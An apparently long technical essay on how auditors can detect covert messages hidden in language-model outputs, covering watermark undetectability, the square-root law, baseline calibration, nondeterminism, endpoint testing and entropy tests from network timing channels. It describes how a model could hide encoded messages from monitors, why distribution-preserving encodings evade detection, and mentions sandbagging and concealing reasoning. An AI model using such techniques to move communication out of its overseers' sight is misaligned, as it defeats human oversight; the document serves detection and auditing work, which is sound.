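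Predictable tokens are a particular problem for codes that must survive editing. When only one token is plausible, the encoder can't choose it to match the next digit of the codeword, so the token acts as an error. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, note that earlier edit-resistant schemes needed more entropy per token as the vocabulary grew, unless they made strong assumptions about the text. They designed a scheme that withstands random substitutions and needs only one bit of surprisal in a fixed share of the tokens.

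Any scheme can survive only a limited amount of editing when entropy is this low. Mazor and colleagues consider a text in which every token is a random choice between "Zero" and "One". By changing up to half the tokens, an editor can turn it into any of about half of all possible texts. A detector that still recognized the watermark in all of these would also flag about half of all unmarked texts.

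### Undetectable in practice and undetectable in principle

Christ and colleagues define undetectability through a test with two models. The investigator, or distinguisher, can send any prompts to both and can choose each prompt after seeing earlier replies. The first model is always the original, $M$. The second is either the original again or a version $W_k$ watermarked with a random secret key $k$. The distinguisher $D$ outputs 1 if it concludes that the second model is watermarked. The watermark is undetectable if every efficient distinguisher satisfies

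$$\left|\Pr[D^{M,M}=1]-\Pr[D^{M,W_k}=1]\right|\le\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

The security parameter $\lambda$ sets the length of the key. "Efficient" means the running time is at most a polynomial in $\lambda$, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $\lambda$.

The first probability is the distinguisher's false-alarm rate and the second is its detection rate, so the definition requires the two to be almost equal for every efficient test. A better baseline would not help the distinguisher, since it can already query the original model as often as its running time allows.

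Some weaker guarantees cover only one reply at a time. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), gives the example of an image watermark that makes a model produce only excellent pictures of dogs. The problem becomes visible only when several pictures are seen together. Undetectability rules this out because it covers any number of replies that an efficient distinguisher could collect. Researchers still use this definition. *Reject and Report* (2026) proves that an image watermark satisfies it, and *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) extends it so that the watermark must also be undetectable to people who hold a detection key that doesn't cover the output in question.

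This kind of undetectability is computational, meaning it holds against investigators with limited computing time. Christ and colleagues' watermark achieves it if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography relies on the same assumption.

A watermark is statistically undetectable if even an investigator with unlimited computing time cannot detect it. No useful watermark with a fixed key meets this standard if the investigator can keep asking for replies. The proof uses a brute-force attack. The investigator collects replies from a possibly watermarked model and an ordinary one, in a number roughly proportional to the length of the key, and runs the watermark detector on them with every possible key. With the right key, the detector flags many more of the watermarked replies than of the ordinary ones. If neither model has a watermark, it is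 very unlikely that any key will produce such a difference.

The attack needs few replies but an enormous amount of computing. A 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values, and trying a trillion of them every second would take about ten billion billion years. So the statistics contain a trace that nobody can find in a practical amount of time. Cachin's bound ignores computing time, so while a small divergence rules out a good test, a large one doesn't guarantee that a good test is practical to run.

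Christ and colleagues point out one exception. If the key is a long list of random values and the model uses each value only once, the watermarked text can have exactly the original distribution until the list runs out.

### The square-root law

An encoder that doesn't match the cover distribution can still escape detection by hiding very little. Under the square-root law, the amount it can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows only with the square root of the text's length. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives an example in which a cover four times as large holds only twice as much of the message.

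The law holds because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the change. If an encoder uses a tenth as many tokens, the divergence per token falls to about a hundredth. Suppose the crude encoder uses only some of the tokens, selected at random by a secret key, and samples the rest normally. The table shows the minimum amount of text a test needs to detect the encoder 90% of the time with a 1% false alarm rate, and how much of the message the sender has transmitted by then.

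| Share of tokens used | Divergence per token (bits) | Minimum tokens for the test | Message bits sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.39 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0024 | 2,300 | 230 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.000024 | 230,000 | 2,300 |

From the second row to the third, the text grows a hundredfold but the message only tenfold. A sender who keeps using one token in ten will eventually give a capable auditor enough evidence to detect the hidden message.

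Both experiments and proofs support the square root law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three ways of hiding messages in digital images against four detection methods, and the results followed the law closely. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proved it for covers whose neighboring parts depend on each other in a simple way, assuming the encoder makes its changes independently. In practice, the law seems to apply to a batch of covers as well as to a single large one. An auditor should therefore pool a suspected sender's transcripts, since each might be too short to test alone.

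But the law doesn't apply to distribution-preserving encodings, whose capacity grows in proportion to the length of the text. The 2009 paper described perfectly secure schemes as unlikely for complex covers such as digital media, because neither side knows the covers' distribution perfectly. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) explains that a sender who did know the distribution could generate innocent-looking images directly from the message. Language models make this much easier for text, because anyone who runs a model can compute its next-token distribution. The sender therefore knows the cover distribution whenever the auditor expects that model's ordinary output.

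The exact form of the law also depends on what the sender can do. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) states that its proofs make fairly restrictive assumptions about hiding methods. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender who changes about $\sqrt n$ symbols in a text of length $n$ can hide about $\sqrt n\log n$ bits, because the choice of which symbols to change also carries information. Ker's *The square root law of steganography* (2017) treats the law as a rule of thumb for careful encoders, though a robust one for imperfect schemes.

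### Where real systems depart from the theory

Cachin's warden knows the cover distribution exactly. A provider that audits its own model knows it almost exactly, because it has the weights, the prompts and the sampling settings. An outside auditor of a commercial chatbot may have none of these, and the provider can change them without notice, which makes it easier for a sender to hide a message. In the four-token example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 produces a divergence of 0.12 bits per token, 120 times the 0.001 bits in the worked example. An auditor who assumed the wrong temperature would therefore mostly detect the difference in temperature rather than a hidden message.

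The theory of distribution-preserving encoding also assumes that the encoder matches the cover distribution exactly, and errors in the match help the auditor. For instance, a sender who sees only the few most probable tokens at each step must leave out the others, which has the same effect as top-k sampling. A sender can also match the wrong distribution. Cachin points out that encrypted digits are perfectly secure if the cover text consists of random digits, but that no warden would let prisoners exchange random digits. Similarly, text that matches a language model perfectly could still stand out where the auditor expects human writing.

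Reusing a key also helps the auditor. Christ and Gunn discuss watermarks that use the same secret random numbers for every reply. Each reply follows the model's distribution exactly, but the replies are not independent, and a repeated prompt gets identical text. In the four-token example, two independent 20-token replies would match about once in four billion times. Storing many sets of random numbers only delays discovery. If one of 1,000 sets is picked at random for each reply, a repeated reply is more likely than not after about 38 queries with the same prompt. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, conclude that several well-known watermarks, including one that cycles through a fixed secret sequence, are detectable when an investigator can make repeated queries. Detection is harder for an auditor who only reads transcripts and never sees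 the same prompt twice.

Wang and Shang also consider existing undetectable watermarks impractical, partly because Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme does not withstand edits. This weakness matters less for covert messages, because two programs that exchange text directly may receive it unedited.

A model acting alone normally can't choose the random numbers used to sample its tokens, because the operator's software supplies them. It could still control its output by making the token it wants almost certain at each step. If an encrypted message determined those tokens in the right proportions, the text could look ordinary, but the next-token distributions would have almost no entropy, and an auditor with records of them could see this at once. If the operator lets the model or another program supply the random numbers, the auditor can replay the generation with known numbers, so that neither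 can use them to control the text.

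## Setting a baseline: how outputs vary for harmless reasons

An auditor usually has to estimate from a sample what harmless output looks like. The estimate goes out of date easily, because a new server or a small change in training can alter a model's text as much as a hidden message would.

### Building the baseline

The baseline sample should come from the same model version as the suspect text, with prompts of the same kind and in the same language, and replies of similar length. The temperature, other sampling settings, serving hardware and serving software should also match. English answers of 200 tokens are a poor baseline for French answers of 800 tokens, even if the same model wrote both.

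The auditor then divides the sample in two, keeping all replies to any one prompt in the same half. The auditor uses one half to choose and adjust the test statistic and the other only to set the threshold, because a statistic chosen for raising few alarms on certain texts will usually raise more on new ones.

The auditor can then set the threshold by counting down from the highest score. Suppose the second half contains 999 transcripts and the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A new harmless transcript is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, whatever the distribution of scores. That 1% is an average over the samples the auditor might have drawn, and about 95% of them would give a real false-alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.7%. Rare behavior may require a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. The auditor could then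 use the highest score among 9,999 transcripts as the threshold, but there is a 5% chance that the real rate would be more than three times the target.

Covert transcripts that get into the baseline raise the threshold. If 100 of the 999 transcripts were covert and had the highest scores, a threshold set at the tenth-highest score would catch only about 10% of similar covert transcripts. Auditors who have the weights can generate a baseline themselves, which rules out interference by the provider. This doesn't help if the model itself hides messages, because the new baseline may contain them too.

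The auditor has to collect a new baseline after every update, including updates to the software around the model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about Claude to three changes in products such as its coding tool. Developers who used the models directly through the programming interface (API) were not affected, so a baseline collected through the API would have been wrong for the coding tool.

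### Odd spaces, goblins and Thai characters

In April 2025, Rumi Technologies found an unusual character, the narrow no-break space, in text from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. It looks much like an ordinary space, but computers store it under a different code. It appeared mainly in longer answers, such as essays, and the older GPT-4o did not produce it. Rumi thought it was a watermark. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* gives some reasons for suspicion, including that the placement looked systematic and that OpenAI had reportedly just begun testing watermarks on images. OpenAI told Rumi that the characters were "a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

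The character came back in GPT-5. A user named Patrik reported on OpenAI's forum that it appeared in headings, table headers and some ordinary prose, and asked whether it was a watermark. It had also started to appear in old conversations that had never contained it, which suggests a change in the model or its servers rather than in the prompts.

OpenAI's statement is the only direct evidence of the cause. Its explanation is plausible, because a watermark that anyone can remove with find-and-replace would be very weak. An auditor could get better evidence from the characters' positions. French typography, for example, puts a narrow no-break space before some punctuation marks. If simple rules like this predicted nearly every occurrence, there would be little room to encode a message or use a secret key in the positions. If the two kinds of space both appeared in otherwise identical contexts,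 a hidden encoding would remain possible.

The goblin case is much better documented. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem especially alarming, but there was a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

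OpenAI found the first clue by sorting ChatGPT's answers by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other answers. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would have spread the mentions more evenly across personalities.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not in other answers. During training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt had grown by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, so the habit had spread. OpenAI also found many goblins in examples used to train GPT-5.5, which suggests that training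 on model-written answers had reinforced the habit.

GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often even though it never had the personality; it had started training before OpenAI found the cause. An outside auditor could have measured the initial rise but would have had no access to the rewards. Without that access, an auditor can't tell whether a word that becomes almost three times as common after an update is a side effect of training or a code word.

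The third case began in August 2025, when some users of Claude got Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. Claude's answers were also getting worse in other ways, and Willison (2025) reports that some users accused Anthropic of degrading its models to save money. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, attributes the problems to bugs and denies that Anthropic degraded its models intentionally.

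The stray characters came from a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, dates the problem to August 25–28 for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and to August 25–September 2 for Sonnet 4.

Two other bugs made the cause harder to find. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*. The other was in the compiler that prepares code for TPUs. Claude ran on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers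 well from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

A bug like this could mislead an auditor who relies on recorded probabilities. If a faulty server gives a Thai character a probability of 0.9 and records that number, the character's surprisal is only 0.15 bits. The character looks strange only when a working copy of the model rescores the text.

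### Identical requests, different replies

The same prompt can get different replies even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token and should therefore give the same reply every time. A difference between replies is thus not enough to show interference. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

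The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, but if it computes $10^{20}-10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The server's load can therefore determine which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same problem in current systems.

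Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The rewritten calculations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for its own version. An auditor who runs the model can accept the slowdown while collecting a baseline, but an outside auditor can't make a provider run the slower version.

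A sender could hide very little information in variation that passes for rounding noise. A choice among 80 replies like these, each 1,000 tokens long, can carry at most $\log_2 80$, or 6.3 bits, which is less than one 8-bit character. When a replay gives a different token from the original, the auditor should check how close the two tokens' probabilities were. Rounding can reverse a near tie, but it is unlikely to explain why a token with a probability of 0.01 was chosen over one with 0.95.

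Rounding also affects text sampled at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts in different batches and measured how much the token probabilities moved. In all four models they tested, and on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Softmax helps explain this, because if rounding shifts one token's score by a small $\delta$, its probability $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is 25 times as large at $p=0.5$ as at $p=0.99$. Recorded probabilities are therefore least stable where more than one token is plausible, which is also where a message could be hidden in the choice of token.

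The number format matters too. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different replies at temperature 0 from the same model on the same hardware when they switched between two common 16-bit formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips also change replies, especially from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. A small early difference can change the rest of the chain. Earlier work summarized in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared twelve configurations on competition mathematics. Accuracy varied by up to 9% and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens.

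Differences between serving programs can be larger still. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models with five popular serving programs and a reference program, at temperature 0, on the same hardware and one request at a time. A small DeepSeek reasoning model answered 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly under the reference program but only 61.9% under the serving program Ollama. Its answers differed between the two programs on 27% of the problems. On a set of difficult science questions, its replies were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter under Ollama.

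If an evaluator and a developer used different serving programs, a gap of this size could easily look like sandbagging. Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings that changed the token scores. They also surveyed 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that few named the serving program, so a published score is often a poor baseline for a new test.

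### Comparing commercial endpoints

Several companies may sell access to the same model, each through its own endpoint (the address where customers send prompts). An auditor can check whether two endpoints behave alike with a two-sample test, which compares two sets of replies without assuming their distributions have a particular shape.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one that needs only text. It counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Let $A_{PP}$ be the average count for two replies from endpoint $P$, $A_{QQ}$ the average for two replies from endpoint $Q$, and $A_{PQ}$ the average for one reply from each. The test statistic is

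$$A_{PP}+A_{QQ}-2A_{PQ}$$

The statistic is zero on average if the endpoints have the same distribution. In the four-token example, swapping the probabilities of "all" and "the" leaves the entropy at 1.75 bits, so comparing entropies can't detect the swap. This test would detect it with enough replies, because for one-token replies the average agreement is 0.331 within each group and 0.319 between the groups, which makes the statistic 0.024.

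The auditor can get a p-value from a permutation test, which shuffles the replies to each prompt between the two groups many times and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. If the endpoints are the same, the original grouping is arbitrary and its statistic should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the original. Because the test shuffles whole replies, it remains valid when tokens within a reply depend on each other.

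In simulations with 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The changes it detected included a watermark and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, even though they accepted a match with either of two number formats. One provider, Perplexity, failed every test, and its replies seemed less varied than the original model's. On one task, its version of a Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as Meta's differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

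The test doesn't show why an endpoint differs, since quantization, a watermark and further training can all trigger it. If about a third of endpoints serve an altered distribution, an auditor who uses Meta's weights as the baseline should expect many alarms unrelated to hidden messages. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that even reputable providers' copies of the same model can differ considerably under this test because their serving software differs.

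Later tests are cheap enough to repeat every hour, so an auditor can find out when a baseline is out of date. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These fluctuate from one request to the next, so a permutation test compares their averages from two periods. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of further training. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints. The rate was 2.2 per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes.

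In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than a quarter of the endpoints they checked reported probabilities, so they relied on text alone. They looked for prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At temperature 0, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and then only one token appears. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog, which said that requests for one Mistral model now went to a completely different one.

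### Allowing for unknown settings

When auditors don't know a provider's settings, they can build a baseline that covers many plausible ones. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this to catch providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which vary the temperature, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the precision of the weights, and the penalties for repetition. For each configuration, the auditor finds the threshold that 5% of simulated honest audits would exceed, then uses the highest one. This keeps the false-alarm rate to at most about 5% under every configuration in the set.

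A threshold that has to cover every temperature separately would be too high to catch much. Mei and colleagues therefore score each reply by how far its surprisal departs from what the model would expect:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprisal. For the earlier text "all", "the", "all", "that", the total surprisal is 7.6 bits and the expected total is 7.0, which gives a score of about 0.4. The auditor recalculates the scores at many temperatures, keeps the temperature at which they add up to roughly zero, and counts the replies that still score above 3. A different temperature shifts the scores of all the replies together, so this adjustment removes most of its effect, but replies from another model still stand out individually.

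With 200 requests, the test flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. When the set of configurations left out the repetition penalties, the test flagged the endpoint run by one model's own developer in 26.9% of audits of short replies. Including them lowered the rate to 3.5%.

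Other harmless variation still caused alarms. One endpoint that added its own system prompt triggered alarms in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, even though the set included a configuration with a system prompt. Endpoints that stored weights in only four bits passed the audits with short replies. With long replies, five such endpoints for Google's Gemma model triggered alarms in between 2% and 53% of audits, though some of these also ignored the requested temperature or added a system prompt.

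A broader baseline also lowers the detection rate. Two earlier tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, detected none of the main substitutions on short replies once their thresholds had to cover the same configurations. When an older Qwen model wrote 10% of the long replies, Mei and colleagues' test detected the substitution in 69% of audits if the older model came from an outside provider, but almost never if it came from the developer's own platform.

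The same trade-off affects tests for hidden messages. The crude encoder that uses only "all" and "the" makes text less surprising, much as a lower temperature does. Mei and colleagues' test would probably miss this encoder, because it would adjust for the apparent temperature change and then count only unusually surprising replies. An auditor looking for hidden messages could use the same method to set a threshold but would need a different statistic.

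### Human writing that looks machine-written

Programs that detect AI-written text face the same problem with human authors. Many use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, and flag text with low perplexity (high predictability), on the theory that models choose likelier words than people do. Mei and colleagues point out that their score at temperature 1, with the sign reversed, is essentially the one used by Fast-DetectGPT, a well-known detector. The difference is that AI-text detectors treat unusually predictable text as suspicious.

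People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which also makes text predictable. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of them as AI-written, but they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. When ChatGPT rewrote the exam essays with richer vocabulary, the share flagged fell to about 12%, because the detectors had been reacting largely to plain wording.

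A false-alarm rate measured on native speakers' essays is a poor guide to the rate for other writers. Likewise, if an auditor calibrates a perplexity test on essays and then applies it to a model's legal boilerplate or simple instructions for children, any low perplexity may come entirely from the genre.

### Reasoning text that is hard to read

Written reasoning needs its own baseline, because reinforcement learning can make it look very different from ordinary answers. In an early example from its 2025 report *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format, but not for readable reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more consistent but slightly lowered the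 model's performance.

Mixed languages would produce high surprisal under a model that expects English, so a test calibrated on polished answers would flag them constantly. A simple, harmless explanation is that training that rewards only the final answer puts little pressure on the wording that leads to it. The small loss in performance suggests that being free to switch languages may have been slightly useful to the model, but reasoning can be useful without concealing anything. The odd wording in o3's reasoning could have a similar origin, although this kind of training could also produce an encoding.

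A suitable baseline is therefore the same model's reasoning on problems of similar difficulty where it would have no reason to hide anything. If the strange wording is just as common there, it is weak evidence of concealment. If it becomes more common only when the model has something to hide, general untidiness doesn't explain the difference.

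## Choosing a statistic: what entropy tests found in network traffic

A baseline shows how a statistic varies over harmless output, but the auditor still has to choose the statistic. Network security researchers have faced the same choice for about two decades, because a sender can hide messages in the timing of Internet traffic. They have tried entropy and many other statistics, and have tested some of them against senders that closely imitate ordinary traffic.

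### Messages in the gaps between packets

Computers send data over a network in small packets. A covert timing channel hides a message in the delays between packets, so the contents of the packets can be entirely innocent. Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, proposed entropy as a way to find such channels. They tested the idea more fully in *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, on four of them:

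- The on-off channel divides time into short intervals. It sends a packet during an interval for a 1 and stays silent for a 0.
- The replay channel starts from a recording of real traffic and splits the recorded delays into a shorter half and a longer half. It picks a random delay from the longer half for a 1 and from the shorter half for a 0.
- The model-based channel fits a mathematical curve to real delays and generates new delays from the curve in a way that encodes the message. It refits the curve every 100 packets to follow changes in the traffic.
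- JitterBug is a device hidden in a keyboard. It holds back keystrokes by up to 20 milliseconds, so that the gaps between packets reveal what the user types.

The first three run on a compromised computer that sends web traffic. JitterBug leaks data through SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers remotely, and can work even if the computer itself is not compromised. It raised the average delay only from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds.

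A first-order statistic depends only on how often each value occurs, so shuffling the delays doesn't change it. A sequential statistic also depends on their order. The replay channel copies how often each delay occurs in real traffic but not the order, so it loses bursts in which one short delay follows another.

### From delays to a score

The entropy tests first sort the delays into bins. Gianvecchio and Wang set the boundaries so that each bin holds an equal share of harmless traffic. For SSH traffic and five bins, typical boundaries were 32, 88, 160 and 305 milliseconds. First-order entropy is the Shannon entropy of the bin numbers. With $Q$ bins it is at most $\log_2 Q$, and a large harmless sample should come close because it fills the bins evenly. The shortfall from $\log_2 Q$ is the KL divergence of the sample from harmless traffic, measured over the bins.

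Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the next delay once the previous ones are known. For patterns of $m$ consecutive bin numbers, it is

$$H(X_m\mid X_1,\dots,X_{m-1})=H(X_1,\dots,X_m)-H(X_1,\dots,X_{m-1})$$

Suppose short and long delays strictly alternate. Each makes up half the sample, so the first-order entropy is 1 bit, but the conditional entropy is zero because each delay determines the next. If a long sample of these delays were shuffled, both entropies would be about 1 bit.

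Longer patterns can reveal more structure, but a sample soon runs out of data. With five bins there are 3,125 possible patterns of five delays, more than a sample of 2,000 delays can contain. Many patterns therefore occur only once. A pattern that occurs once has only one observed continuation, which makes the next delay look perfectly predictable, so the estimate falls towards zero even for random delays. Gianvecchio and Wang borrowed a correction from research on heart and brain recordings:

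$$\text{CCE}_m=\text{CE}_m+u_m\,\text{EN}_1$$

Here $\text{CE}_m$ is the conditional entropy estimated from the sample, $u_m$ is the share of patterns of length $m$ that occur only once, and $\text{EN}_1$ is the first-order entropy. As $m$ grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The test computes the sum for increasing $m$ and takes the minimum, called the corrected conditional entropy. With five bins, a strictly repeating sequence scores close to zero and a random one close to the maximum of 2.32 bits. Harmless web traffic averaged 1.96 bits.

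Many narrow bins show small changes in the delays, while a few wide ones leave enough data to recognize patterns, so Gianvecchio and Wang used 65,536 bins for first-order entropy and five for corrected conditional entropy. They chose five without using any covert traffic. They shuffled 100 samples of web traffic, scored the originals and the shuffled copies using two to ten bins, and found that the two sets of scores did not overlap when they used five to eight.

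The last step is to set the cutoff. For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the cutoff is the 99th percentile of harmless scores if high scores are suspicious, or the 1st percentile if low scores are. The 2007 version took its cutoffs from the same harmless samples it used to measure false alarms, which more or less guaranteed a rate of 1%. The longer version took them from separate training traffic. Its false-alarm rates on new harmless samples were 0% or 1% for web traffic and 1% to 3% for SSH.

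Setting the cutoff by percentile made a large difference. Corrected conditional entropy scores for harmless traffic had a standard deviation of 0.149, so a bell-curve approximation would put the upper cutoff at about 2.31. The actual 99th percentile was 2.16, because the scores were strongly skewed towards low values. Replay-channel samples averaged 2.22 and hardly varied, so the test caught all of them with the percentile cutoff but would have caught almost none with the bell-curve cutoff.

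### What each test caught

Gianvecchio and Wang ran each test on 100 harmless and 100 covert samples per channel, with 2,000 packets in each sample. They compared the entropy tests with two older tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a first-order test, measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the sample and of harmless traffic. The regularity test, which is sequential, measures how much the spread of the delays changes between blocks of 100 packets. The table gives the share of covert samples that each test detected.

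| Channel | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Regularity | First-order entropy | Corrected conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | 100% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Replay | 1% | 4% | 2% | 100% |
| Model-based | 3% | 2% | 55% | 95% |
| JitterBug | 3% | 3% | 100% | 4% |

Neither first-order test detected the replay channel, as expected from its design. The result for JitterBug was the opposite. It holds back real keystrokes by at most 20 milliseconds without reordering them, which rarely moves a delay into a different one of the five wide bins. The shift was detectable with 65,536 narrow bins, and the average first-order entropy fell from 10.7 to 8.2 bits.

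The model-based channel also imitated the order of delays, but too strongly. After a burst, its refitted curve produced mostly short delays for the next 100 packets, which made the traffic more predictable than real traffic. The channel's corrected conditional entropy averaged 1.16, well below the 1.96 for harmless traffic, while the replay and on-off channels scored above 1.96.

An auditor who doesn't know which channel to expect therefore has to watch for both high and low scores. Two entropy tests with two cutoffs each, all set at a 1% false-alarm rate, could together flag up to about 4% of harmless samples. Keeping the total at 1% would require setting each cutoff at 0.25%, and 100 training samples are too few to do that. They are also too few to confirm a 1% rate, since one false alarm in 100 samples is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%.

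The regularity test failed because harmless traffic varied so much. The test computes the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the delays in each block, takes the relative difference $|\sigma_i-\sigma_j|/\sigma_i$ for each pair of blocks, and reports the standard deviation of those differences. If one block has a standard deviation of 1 millisecond and a later one has 500, their relative difference is 499. Harmless web traffic had an average score of 35.7 with a standard deviation of 36.6, and the 1% cutoff was 0.41. The replay channel averaged 7.8, less than a quarter of the harmless average, and still almost always passed. Its average corrected conditional entropy was only 13% above the harmless one, but that test caught every sample. An auditor choosing a statistic should therefore look at how far the harmless scores spread towards the covert ones, since a large gap between averages can be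 useless.

Detection also depended on sample size. Corrected conditional entropy detected nearly all replay samples with more than about 700 delays, but its detection rate for the model-based channel fell from 100% at 2,200 delays to 27% at 500. First-order entropy detected JitterBug less reliably in samples of fewer than 1,600 delays. The replay channel sends one bit per delay, so 700 delays can carry 87 characters, and a password would leak long before the test could reliably detect the channel.

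### The same tests on other traffic

Faber (2021), in *Investigating the efficiency of detection methods against network covert timing channels*, ran 18 tests against eight channels in traffic from the Delft University of Technology. Faber also added simulated jitter, the small random delays that occur in any network, with standard deviations of 1 to 5 milliseconds.

The first-order entropy test failed when jitter was added to a simple channel that uses only two delays, such as 10 milliseconds for a 0 and 20 for a 1. Without jitter, all the channel's packets fall into two bins and the entropy is very low, so the test caught nearly everything. With 1 millisecond of jitter it caught nothing, because 2,000 delays leave most of the 65,536 bins empty. The score then mainly reflects how often several delays land in the same very narrow bin, and a little noise separates them. A test based on KL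 divergence kept working in most cases because it compares each bin's share of the delays with that bin's share in harmless traffic. Entropy discards that information, as it did when "all" and "the" swapped probabilities.

Some of the original results also reversed. Faber counted a test as successful against a channel if it detected at least 50% of covert samples with at most 20% false alarms under every setting tried. This standard is lenient, since a test that barely meets it is only 2.5 times as likely to flag a covert sample as a legitimate one. By this standard, corrected conditional entropy succeeded against JitterBug in SSH traffic, where Gianvecchio and Wang had found it nearly useless, but failed against the replay channel, which it had detected every time in their experiment. Differences in the traffic may explain the JitterBug result. Average SSH delays in Delft were under a third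 of a second on eight of the ten days, so the five bins were probably narrower and a small added delay could more easily move a packet into the next bin.

The best test also depended on the protocol. A rank test that compares successive stretches of the same connection detected the replay and model-based channels in SSH traffic, but no channels in encrypted web traffic. No combination of the 18 tests detected all eight channels in either kind of traffic.

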